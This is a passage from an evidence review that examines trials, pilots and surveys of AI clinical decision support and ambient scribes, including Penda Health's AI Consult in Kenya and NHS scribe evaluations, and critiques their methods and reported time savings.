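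Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the more sensitive version's rates, the checker would flag 37 of those notes and 56 of the other 900. Most alerts would be false, and 63 faulty notes would go unflagged. If clinicians read those 63 notes less carefully because the checker had not flagged them, it could do more harm than good. Fox and colleagues did not test how clinicians respond to the checker's alerts.

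False alarms are also common in checks of record summaries. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for unsupported statements in Scout's output, then checked 187 statements by hand. The model had correctly passed 170 of them, but 11 of the 17 it flagged were supported by the record.

A checker's results also depend on its instructions. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study to Fox and colleagues' tests, AI models reviewed possible errors in notes from three commercial scribes. The researchers kept the models and evidence the same and changed only the instruction about how strictly to judge. The share of possible errors that the models confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a supplier reports that an AI checker found errors in only a few notes, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also discloses the instructions.

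Doctors disagree about omissions too. *OmitEHR* (November 2026) describes software that ranks facts missing from AI summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them thought the omission mattered for 56.4% of the suggestions, but both did for only 28.4%. They agreed that 24 of the 25 summaries lacked something important. The software did much better than a checker based on GPT-5-mini, for which both clinicians accepted only 6.8% of suggestions. But a doctor using the software would still have to read and dismiss several suggestions per summary.

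*A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*, registered at the University of California, San Francisco, will test software that looks for safety hazards in AI-generated care plans. The researchers will measure how accurate its warnings are, how many each clinician receives and how often clinicians accept them.

### The clinician's own consultation

Unlike the participants in all these experiments, a GP who reads a scribe's note straight after the consultation has heard what the patient said. No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians find errors planted in a scribe's notes of their own consultations, so the detection rate for the most familiar kind of NHS check is unknown. Biro's detection rate of one third could be too low for a note checked while memory is fresh, or too high for one checked hours later.

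Older work on dictation suggests that human review can remove most errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. But professional transcriptionists took part in that process, and speech recognition errors often produce obvious nonsense, which LLM drafts rarely contain.

Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent writing makes clinicians trust AI text more, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test it by putting the same error in a polished draft and a rough one. Raka and colleagues write that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in scribe notes, even though trainees are still learning what a good note contains. They propose simulated consultations followed by a note with planted errors, which would both teach and measure this skill.

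The next large experiment may not fill these gaps. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, plans a randomised trial of AI-drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. The trial will measure note quality and the time doctors spend on records, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Unless the researchers also keep the original drafts and check them for errors, they will not be able to tell whether a final note is good because the doctor corrected the draft or because the draft was already good.

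## Trials in working clinics

In a working clinic, researchers can see what clinicians do under normal pressure and what happens to patients afterwards, but they usually have no answer key or planted errors. They can use process measures, which record what clinicians do and write, such as how often they choose the wrong drug, and patient outcomes, such as whether people recover or need hospital treatment.

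Much of the evidence on decision support comes from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its electronic record. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the first version. The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a section and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but need not act on.

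### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the second version, which ran on GPT-4o, in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had access and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for March and April 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

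| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

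The reliance on notes is a bigger problem. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with it and 490 without. A clinician who examined a child properly but did not write it down would appear to have made an error. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

Clinicians also spent longer on each visit with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The difference was greatest when the tool ran many checks, which suggests that they spent the extra time responding to it.

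Giving clinicians the software was not enough to change what they did. Penda ran the tool silently for the comparison group, recording the warnings those clinicians would have seen. At first, clinicians who could see red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians who could not. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. In the month before the coaching and comparisons began, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

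A green signal was also weak reassurance that the diagnosis was correct. The raters judged that there was a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green.

OpenAI supplied the model, funded the research, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. The raters did not know who had the tool, which limits the scope for bias, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result.

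Patients' reports showed no clear benefit from the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with it and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

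### Treatment failure after two weeks

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined patient outcomes more thoroughly. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. The researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

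Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the split between the AI and non-AI groups differed greatly by clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients tended to do worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

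The paper is inconsistent about how it handled 254 visits, less than 3% of all visits, in which patients may have ended up in the wrong group. According to its methods section, the main analysis included these visits, but the published totals leave them out.

Process measures improved in this trial too. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI. But the interface let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the experts may have been rating some text generated by the model. Specific actions, such as choosing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure, did not clearly improve.

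Several things could have kept outcomes similar. Most patients got better in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Penda had made the first version of AI Consult available in 2024, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from it. Clinicians also often did not fully follow the advice. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert messages mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Under-use of good advice was therefore a larger problem in this sample than over-trust.

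Encouragingly, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the long delay in the earlier study may not be inevitable. However, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review published in October (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), still described the effects of such tools on decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain.

### Why rare harms need very large trials

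Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of individual patients because a clinician who has learned from the tool cannot forget it for the next patient. This makes each patient less informative. Patients who see the same clinician share that clinician's habits, so their results tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this clustering with a design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × similarity

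Similarity is 0 if the results of patients who share a clinician are no more alike than those of any other patients, and 1 if they are identical. The researchers planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a similarity of just under 0.006. Even with so little similarity, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 whose results were independent.

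The researchers chose the trial's size to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The most serious outcomes were much rarer. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

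If a tool doubled the rate of a serious harm from one to two patients in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With a design effect of 1.5, it would need about 70,000.

The reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to AI Consult. But even if it caused no serious harm among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,600, the upper limit at the 95% confidence level. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so there could be up to about 250 serious harms a year.

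Individual cases can reveal problems too rare to count reliably. Korom and colleagues describe an infant who died after a visit early in the rollout. The tool generated several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen, but its warnings were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Helpful and harmful advice in 1,469 visits

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of Penda's first, button-operated version, checked individual records for harm. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked GPT-4o for advice.

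The reviewers first read the notes the clinician had written before getting the AI's advice. If they saw a risk to the patient, they rated how likely harm was and how severe it could be, from mild to life-threatening. They then looked for harmful recommendations in the AI's advice and compared the clinician's final notes with the originals. They attributed a change to the AI only if it matched something specific in the advice.

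| Finding | Visits | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the notes before the advice | 547 | 37% |
| That risk fully removed after the advice | 67 | 4.6% |
| That risk partly removed | 51 | 3.5% |
| Harmful recommendation in the advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation fully or partly adopted | 67 | 4.6% |
| New risk from a change unrelated to the advice | 13 | 0.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that existing risk was "fully mitigated" in 118 visits (8.0%), but the detailed results show that it was fully removed in 67 of these and partly removed in the other 51.

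Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice but 58% of harmful advice. The 22% appears to be the 118 improved visits as a share of all 547 visits with an initial risk, including some where the advice was not helpful. In another 362 visits, clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. Uptake across only these two groups is 25%, still well below the 58% for harmful advice.

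This does not show that clinicians find bad advice more persuasive. To benefit from good advice, they had to change a plan they had already written down and perhaps explained to the patient. When the team later audited the recommendations rated as major safety concerns, it found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes, which a clinician could "adopt" by doing nothing. Some of the 67 harmful recommendations left in the final notes may therefore have reinforced an existing risk without adding a new one.

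The study also gives a rough measure of how often clinicians detect harmful advice in practice. They did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations (42%). However, they made no change in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so they may have avoided some bad advice simply by ignoring the tool. The true detection rate could therefore be lower than 42%.

The results depended heavily on the reviewers' judgement. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns, and only about a tenth of the records had a second reviewer. The study had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have corrected their plans without AI. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the AI's advice. Penda staff helped write all three papers on AI Consult, and no outside organisation has yet repeated these results in another clinic network.

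### Logged time and reported burden with scribes

Two US randomised trials, both published in NEJM AI, compared time recorded by software with clinicians' own reports. The first, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. It covered 72,000 patient visits, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

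| Result | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Logged time on notes, compared with usual care | −1.7% (could be chance) | −9.5% |
| Reported task load (0–400) | −39.9 | −31.7 (could be chance) |
| Reported work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 | −0.23 (could be chance) |

DAX users reported less burden even though the logs showed no clear time saving. The scribe may have made the work easier without making it faster, as happened with the discharge summary tool described earlier. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and those who had hoped for one and got one may have rated their work more favourably as a result.

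The averages also include the many visits in which doctors did not use their scribe. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If its whole saving came from those visits, it cut note time in them by about a third.

The University of Wisconsin trial tested an AI scribe made by the company Abridge with 66 clinicians. The presentation *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge design, in which all participants eventually receive the tool but start at randomly assigned times. Clinicians got the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

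Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports a 20% reduction in burnout, 21 minutes less time on notes and 30 minutes less work outside working hours. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* confirms that the saving on notes was per day and adds that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside working hours fell to about 11 minutes and could have been due to chance. The saving on notes changed little, at about 20 minutes after a similar correction.

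A larger, non-randomised study followed in 2026. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, it compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* reports that scribe users saw about one extra patient every two weeks, with no significant change in their use of the electronic record outside working hours. The senior researcher thought the time savings were too small to fully explain changes in burnout. Clinicians who take up a scribe may differ from those who don't, a difference that randomisation would have balanced out.

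Neither randomised trial measured how many errors clinicians missed. The Los Angeles doctors said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, but they could not report the ones they missed. In Wisconsin, an LLM graded 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 for accuracy on a five-point scale, but the researchers did not count the dangerous errors in them.

The logs do not separate checking from writing either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in China that did time doctors reading AI-written text. A chatbot running on a small GPT-4 model questioned patients and wrote a report, which specialists read before the appointment in an average of 15 seconds. Their consultations then lasted 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used the chatbot.

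Software could not reliably distinguish the specialists' notes for the two groups, which Tao and colleagues took as evidence that doctors had not simply copied the AI. An occasional copied error could still have gone unnoticed. The specialists could question the patient after reading the report, which a GP reading a summary alone cannot do.

### What carries over to the NHS

None of these trials took place in the NHS. The University of Birmingham helped run the Kenyan cluster trial with UK research support, but all the clinicians and patients were in Kenya.

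UK GPs train for much longer than clinical officers and probably make fewer of the errors that AI Consult corrected. If GPs made a diagnostic error in a hypothetical 5% of visits, the same 16% relative reduction would avoid one error in every 125 visits instead of one in every 18.

The balance between benefit and harm could also change if GPs' notes contain fewer risks. In the safety study, 37% of the original notes contained a risk, and clinicians removed or reduced about 22% of those risks after seeing the advice. They also adopted harmful advice in 4.6% of all visits. If only 10% of a GP's notes contained a risk and the other rates stayed the same, the GP would remove or reduce a risk in about 2.2% of visits and adopt harmful advice in 4.6%. The two percentages would be equal if 21% of notes contained a risk. This calculation ignores severity and is probably too pessimistic for a GP using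 a current model, because GPs may resist bad advice better and newer models probably give less of it.

The patients also differed, as only 136 of the 9,347 people in the cluster trial (1.5%) were over 55. The trial therefore provides little evidence about frail patients who take many medicines, the group for whom the LLM in the Cheshire and Merseyside study performed worst. An LLM's second opinion is more likely to be wrong for these patients, although they may have the most to gain from one.

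AI Consult depended on a shared electronic record and on notes typed during the visit. Penda had to coach some clinicians to record decisions before the patient went to the pharmacy. NHS hospitals where staff still write some notes by hand could not run it in the same way. A GP who consults ChatGPT separately has to decide when to ask, as clinicians did with Penda's first version. Clinicians in Kenya used that version in 47% of consultations.

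GPT-4o also made errors specific to the local setting. It interpreted "FGC", which Penda's clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A supplier could correct such mistakes for Kenya and still need to test its product on the abbreviations and prescribing habits of an NHS trust.

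The scribe results may transfer more easily, because writing up a consultation is a similar task in both countries. But the median Wisconsin clinician saw 50 patients a week, and many GPs who use scribes see that many in two days. Those GPs have less time to check each draft, and if their notes are shorter, a scribe saves them less typing on each one. The Wisconsin trial also recruited only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, so a trust that required all its staff to use one might save less time.

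Suppliers can also change a product after a trial has ended. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may work differently in week 15 than in week 2. The hospital had no control over updates and no notice of sudden ones, so their team checked time and usage data every two weeks for unexpected changes. A trust would need similar monitoring even if the trial had taken place in its own clinics.

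## NHS pilots and staff surveys

The NHS's own evidence on scribes and AI assistants comes mostly from pilots, in which staff try a tool for some weeks or months and then describe the experience. Their answers are good evidence of whether they like the tool, but weaker evidence of how much time it saves, because staff have to estimate this. The answers are weakest as evidence of safety, because staff can report only the errors they notice.

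The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) is funding a national evaluation of scribes. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) describes its first phase, a review of published studies. Most of these studies showed that clinicians spent less time on notes, but they rarely looked at what clinicians did with the time saved, or at safety.

### Observed consultations in London

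The most thorough NHS evaluation so far is Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between May 2024 and April 2025, its innovation unit tested the Tortus scribe in the hospital's clinics and at seven other London organisations: three general or community hospitals, a GP surgery, a mental health service, an A&E department and the ambulance service. NHS England paid for the work, according to *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients*, from St George's Hospital, whose A&E department took part. Tortus supplied the scribe and improved it during the study, but kept to one version at each site.

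At five sites, observers sat in the consulting room and used a timing app to record each switch between talking, typing and reading. They watched each clinician in at least nine consultations without the scribe, then at least nine with it. The main analysis covered 104 clinicians. "Direct care" meant talking to, listening to or examining the patient while doing nothing else.

| Median | Without scribe | With scribe |
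|---|---|---|
| Share of session spent on direct care | 70.0% | 86.5% |
| Length of session | 18.4 minutes | 16.9 minutes |

The study's headline 23.5% increase in direct care is the relative rise in the share of session time spent on it. Great Ormond Street Hospital reported this as "nearly a quarter more time with patients" in *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits for patients and clinicians* (2025). That is too high because sessions also became shorter, so direct care rose from roughly 12.9 minutes to 14.6, or about 13%. The other headline figure, an 8% reduction in appointment length, compares the medians of all sessions. When the researchers compared each clinician's average with and without the scribe, sessions were 5.9% shorter (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 9.6).

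Observers timed all this, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. But the analysis excluded work clinicians did after the patient left, although observers had recorded it for a short period. Much of the checking happens at the end of the consultation, when the scribe delivers its draft. If a clinician stopped typing during appointments but spent three minutes correcting the draft afterwards, the figures would show more direct care and a shorter session, even if the total work had grown.

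Leaving out work done after the appointment could also have hidden a benefit, since clinicians without a scribe often write up their notes then. In the study's survey, clinicians said they had completed more of their notes by the end of a clinic when they used the scribe, but there was little difference for letters. Some found that editing took up the time they had saved, and one wrote letters from scratch because it was quicker than correcting the scribe's version.

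In the main study, only the ambulance service's telephone hub reported scores for the quality of notes, and the researchers did not score notes at the other sites. Scribe users at the hub averaged 98.5% and their colleagues 98.2%, but the published report does not explain the scoring. In an earlier phase, assessors had scored notes and letters against a checklist, but they disagreed so much, and the scoring took so long, that the researchers abandoned it and asked clinicians for their opinions instead. Clinicians were more satisfied than before with the time and effort that checking took, but not with the accuracy, completeness or relevance of their notes. In interviews, some described invented diagnoses, which were rare, and frequent omissions of negative findings such as "no weight loss".

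### Four scribes in Oxford

Oxford University Hospitals tested scribes from Accurx, Heidi, Lyrebird and Tortus between July and November 2025. The pilot had 136 users, according to Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026). The trust announced in *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026) that the scribes had produced "consistently accurate clinical records with only minor edits needed". The announcement did not mention hallucinations, but the trust's full evaluation covered them, according to HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026).

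| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who reported saving time | 88% |
| Logged uses in which the user agreed that the record was accurate | 81.5% |
| Logged outputs that needed editing for accuracy | 37.3% |
| Users who met at least one hallucination | 44.4% |

The hallucinations included advice that nobody had given, an extra person in the room and made-up growth measurements. The trust called the time savings "measurable", but they were clinicians' estimates. The published answer categories also overlap: 47.3% of clinicians estimated a saving of 1–10 minutes per encounter and 45.5% estimated 5–15 minutes, so an estimate of seven minutes would fit either.

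The hallucination figures are hard to reconcile. Users logged 398 uses, roughly three per person, and made 24 edits to remove hallucinations, or about six per 100 uses. At this rate, only about 17% of users should have encountered a hallucination. For 44% to have encountered one, each person would have needed nine or ten uses. Staff may have used the scribes far more often than they logged, or the people who answered the final survey may have been the heaviest users. The log is therefore a poor guide to how often these products hallucinate. Its size is also uncertain, because Digital Health reports 160 uses.

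### Savings estimated from memory

In the August 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, published in 2026, 80% of the 141 GPs who used a scribe said it had reduced the time they spent on documentation, and 30% said it had done so greatly. Of the same GPs, 32% often or always found errors, 57% often or almost always corrected them, and 14% rated the errors as significant to critical.

These answers are consistent, because correcting a flawed draft can still be quicker than typing a note. But the survey did not ask for times in minutes. Each GP had to compare from memory how much work they did before and do now, and decide whether reading a draft counts as documentation. If a GP used to type for three minutes per patient and now checks a draft for two, the saving is one minute, but a GP who thinks only of the typing would remember saving three.

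Clinicians can reduce this problem by recording times on the day. *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry* (Stanton, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) used daily time sheets to test version 1 of the Anathem scribe in an NHS child mental health clinic in London from July to October 2024. The median administration time per patient, including notes, letters and referrals, fell from 27 minutes to 10.

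The fall is large, but the records behind it are incomplete. Clinicians filled in time sheets for only about half of the 354 consultations in which they used the scribe, and one of the ten clinicians accounted for 135 of those consultations. Clinicians could also write notes by hand whenever they preferred, so they may have used the scribe for simpler cases.

The clinic's satisfaction scores are harder to trust. Clinicians were happy with the accuracy of manual notes in 13% of responses and with the accuracy of the scribe's notes in 92%. Each clinician rated manual notes once, so the 13% is probably one person out of eight. They rated the scribe after each use, so one frequent user who liked it could account for dozens of favourable responses.

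### Forty-three minutes a day

The best-known NHS figure for time saved by AI comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant for emails, meetings and documents. The UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced in October 2025 that Copilot could save staff an average of 43 minutes a day. More than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations took part. The announcement does not explain the method, but Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) states that the results are based on participants' own reports.

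Users find it hard to estimate how much time they saved. Someone who asks Copilot to summarise a long email chain never finds out how long reading it would have taken, or whether they would have read it at all. They may also forget the minutes spent rewording the request or checking the summary against the emails.

The government's totals suggest a much smaller saving than 43 minutes a day. The government estimated that a full roll-out would save up to 400,000 hours a month, and it based its cost estimate on 100,000 users. If each user works 20 days a month, that is up to 12 minutes a day each. A saving of 43 minutes a day would total about 1.4 million hours a month.

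Part of that total seems to be an assumed time saving per meeting multiplied by the number of meetings. The government expected Copilot to save 83,333 hours of note-taking a month and put the number of online meetings at over one million. Saving five minutes in each of a million meetings comes to 83,333 hours. A trial would have to measure whether staff really save five minutes per meeting.

After the trial, NHS England decided to give Copilot to 505,000 staff. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the deployment at roughly £120 million. The 43-minute saving may be about right for some staff, such as managers who spend the day in meetings, but it gives almost no indication of how much time a nurse or doctor would save on clinical notes.

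### Reported time against timed work

Few evaluations both asked clinicians about time and measured it. The table shows three comparisons. In order, they come from Great Ormond Street's small outpatient pilot before the main study, the ambulance service in the main study, and the Los Angeles randomised trial.

| Setting | What clinicians reported | What observers or logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Children's outpatient clinics, 11 clinicians | The share who felt they had enough time with patients rose by 19% | Consultations stayed at 20 minutes on average |
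| London Ambulance Service | One clinician estimated taking about 30% more calls | 15% more patients per hour by telephone, 0.7% fewer per shift in ambulances |
| Los Angeles, DAX Copilot | Lower task load | No clear reduction in time on notes |

In each case, the staff's reports were more favourable than the measurements, though not necessarily wrong. A clinician who no longer types while a parent is talking may well feel less rushed in the same 20 minutes, and the ambulance clinician may have been unusually fast. But a manager who took these reports to mean that minutes had been saved would book more appointments than the staff had time for.

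### Volunteers, dropouts and missing comparisons

Logged time can also mislead if the tool's users differ from non-users. In the ambulance service's telephone hub, scribe users took an average of 15 minutes per assessment in April 2025, while their colleagues took 17. The hub had 11 pilot users, and Great Ormond Street Hospital published no figures for how fast they had worked before. Clinicians throughout the study had volunteered and may already have been quicker with computers, so some or all of the two-minute difference could have existed without the scribe.

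Some clinicians also drop out during a study. At the five observed sites, 120 clinicians joined, but only 70 completed the surveys both before and after using the scribe. Clinicians who give up on a scribe have little reason to complete a second survey about it. At one early site, 86% of respondents gave the scribe a low score when asked whether they would recommend it. The researchers attributed this partly to problems with training, templates and microphones, and later sites were more positive.

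Only current users answered the GP survey's detailed questions, so the results leave out GPs who had tried a scribe and stopped. Derksen and colleagues' survey a few weeks later included 136 former users and about 240 current ones, so about 36% of the GPs who had tried a scribe had stopped using it. If none of the former users had saved time, the share reporting a saving would fall from 80% of current users to about 51% of everyone who had tried one. Some former users probably did save time and stopped for other reasons, so the true figure would lie between the two.

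Clinicians in St George's A&E department saw an average of 9.10 patients per shift before the scribe and 10.36 with it, and the record system showed that they finished their first note sooner. These logged results are encouraging, but the department had no comparison group working without the scribe over the same period. If more patients arrived, or if they were less ill, clinicians would have seen more of them per shift anyway.

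York Health Economics Consortium, which Great Ormond Street commissioned, used the A&E data to estimate that scribes for all 11,055 A&E doctors in England would create extra capacity worth £658 million a year. The estimate is based on 24 clinicians in one department and assumes that they could spend 80% of the time saved on seeing more patients. However, a doctor who finishes a note six minutes early cannot see another patient if every cubicle is full. The consortium also warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere.

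### The first weeks with a new tool

Most clinicians at the observed sites used the scribe in only about ten timed consultations, with trainers available to help. Early enthusiasm and extra support may make a tool look better than it will a year later. But early results can also understate the benefit, because people get faster with practice. The child mental health clinicians said they saved more time with continued use.

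A short pilot probably makes a tool look safer than it will be in long-term use, because people tend to check an unfamiliar tool closely. In Great Ormond Street's interviews, trust in the scribe grew with use. One clinician became comfortable that it was capturing the conversation and had probably stopped taking separate notes by the end of the second clinic. Another found "mother" in a note instead of "father", which "taught me to be extra careful". Clinicians who don't catch such an error early have less reason to stay careful, and a pilot that ends after ten consultations can't show how closely they will check notes after a thousand.

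### Errors that nobody noticed

Staff surveys leave out any errors that staff missed. Oxford staff made 24 edits for hallucinations, or six per 100 logged uses, but this equals the hallucination rate only if they found every one. Their detection rate is unknown. If they found one in three, as the doctors did in Biro and colleagues' experiment with faulty replies to patients, the drafts would have contained 18 hallucinations per 100 uses, and 12 of them would have stayed in the record.

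The number of errors users report is therefore a minimum, and it falls when they check less. If error reports fell over a year, a trust could not tell whether the scribe had improved or its staff had stopped checking. Opinions about safety have the same weakness. Most of the doctors in Biro's experiment considered the drafts safe to use.

Error reports can help identify where an AI scribe performs poorly. GPs in the survey by Blease and colleagues named consultations with several people in the room (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose main language was not English (31%). Oxford's staff also saw the more serious hallucinations mostly in consultations that were complex, less structured or had several speakers. Because users of different products in general practice and in hospital reported problems in similar situations, a trust has good reason to test those situations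 first.

### Workload, burnout and acceptance

Surveys are the right way to measure burnout and perceived workload, because these are experiences that keystroke logs can't capture. In the Great Ormond Street study, 122 clinicians rated their workload with and without the scribe on a standard questionnaire developed at NASA. The median fell from 5.83 without the scribe to 5.08 with it, on a scale of 0 to 10. The clinicians knew when they were using the scribe, so they may have given lower ratings because they hoped it would help. The Los Angeles trial, which assigned doctors at random, also found a lower reported task load with one of its two scribes, so the effect is probably not just due to who volunteered.

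Staff comments can reveal benefits that an average would hide. A clinician with dyslexia used to finish shifts feeling that "my brain had been torn in two" from assessing patients and writing notes at the same time, and felt much calmer with the scribe. For that person, the tool might be worth having even if it saved no time. Comments also reveal drawbacks. One clinician worried that faster notes would mean "patient after patient after patient", and said that typing up a consultation was part of how they processed it.

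It is also fairly clear that patients will accept a scribe, because they had to make a real choice. At the observed London sites, 92% of invited patients or parents agreed to a consultation with the scribe and an observer. In Oxford, 99.7% of patients consented to the scribe. The London patients were about as satisfied with their consultations with the scribe as without it. However, only 27% of those in the scribe consultations returned a survey, and satisfaction was already so high that it had little room to rise.

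### Turning a pilot into strong evidence

Better NHS studies are under way. Shand and Morris plan to follow AI scribes at several NHS sites to see how they change the work and whether the expected benefits appear. According to NIHR's *AI voice technology pilot in emergency departments*, the Royal Devon hospital trust is running a 12-month pilot in emergency departments that will also assess the safety and quality of records.

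A department the size of St George's A&E, with 90 clinical staff, could get much stronger evidence for little more than the cost of an ordinary pilot. It could offer everyone the scribe, but randomly assign half to start in the first month and half in the seventh. For six months, the two groups would treat the same mix of patients under the same pressures. The analysis would keep all clinicians in their assigned groups, including those who stopped using the scribe.

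The record system could log the time each clinician spends on notes during and after the shift, and the scribe could log how long each draft stays open before approval. A draft can be open without anyone reading it, so an observer would need to watch a sample of these checks. Repeating the measurements after a year would show whether the savings had lasted and whether clinicians still spent as long checking drafts.

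The hospital would also have to keep the drafts and, with patients' consent, recordings of some consultations. Reviewers who had not written the notes could compare the signed notes with the recordings. Great Ormond Street's assessors could not agree on overall quality, so the reviewers should count defined errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. They should do the same for notes that clinicians wrote without the scribe, because those contain errors too.

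## Audits of signed notes and incident reports

Once a scribe is in routine use, a hospital can learn about its errors by auditing a sample of notes or by waiting for staff and patients to report problems. An audit of signed notes would show which errors remain after the clinician's check, but the most detailed audit from working clinics examined the drafts before that check.

### Doctors rating their own drafts

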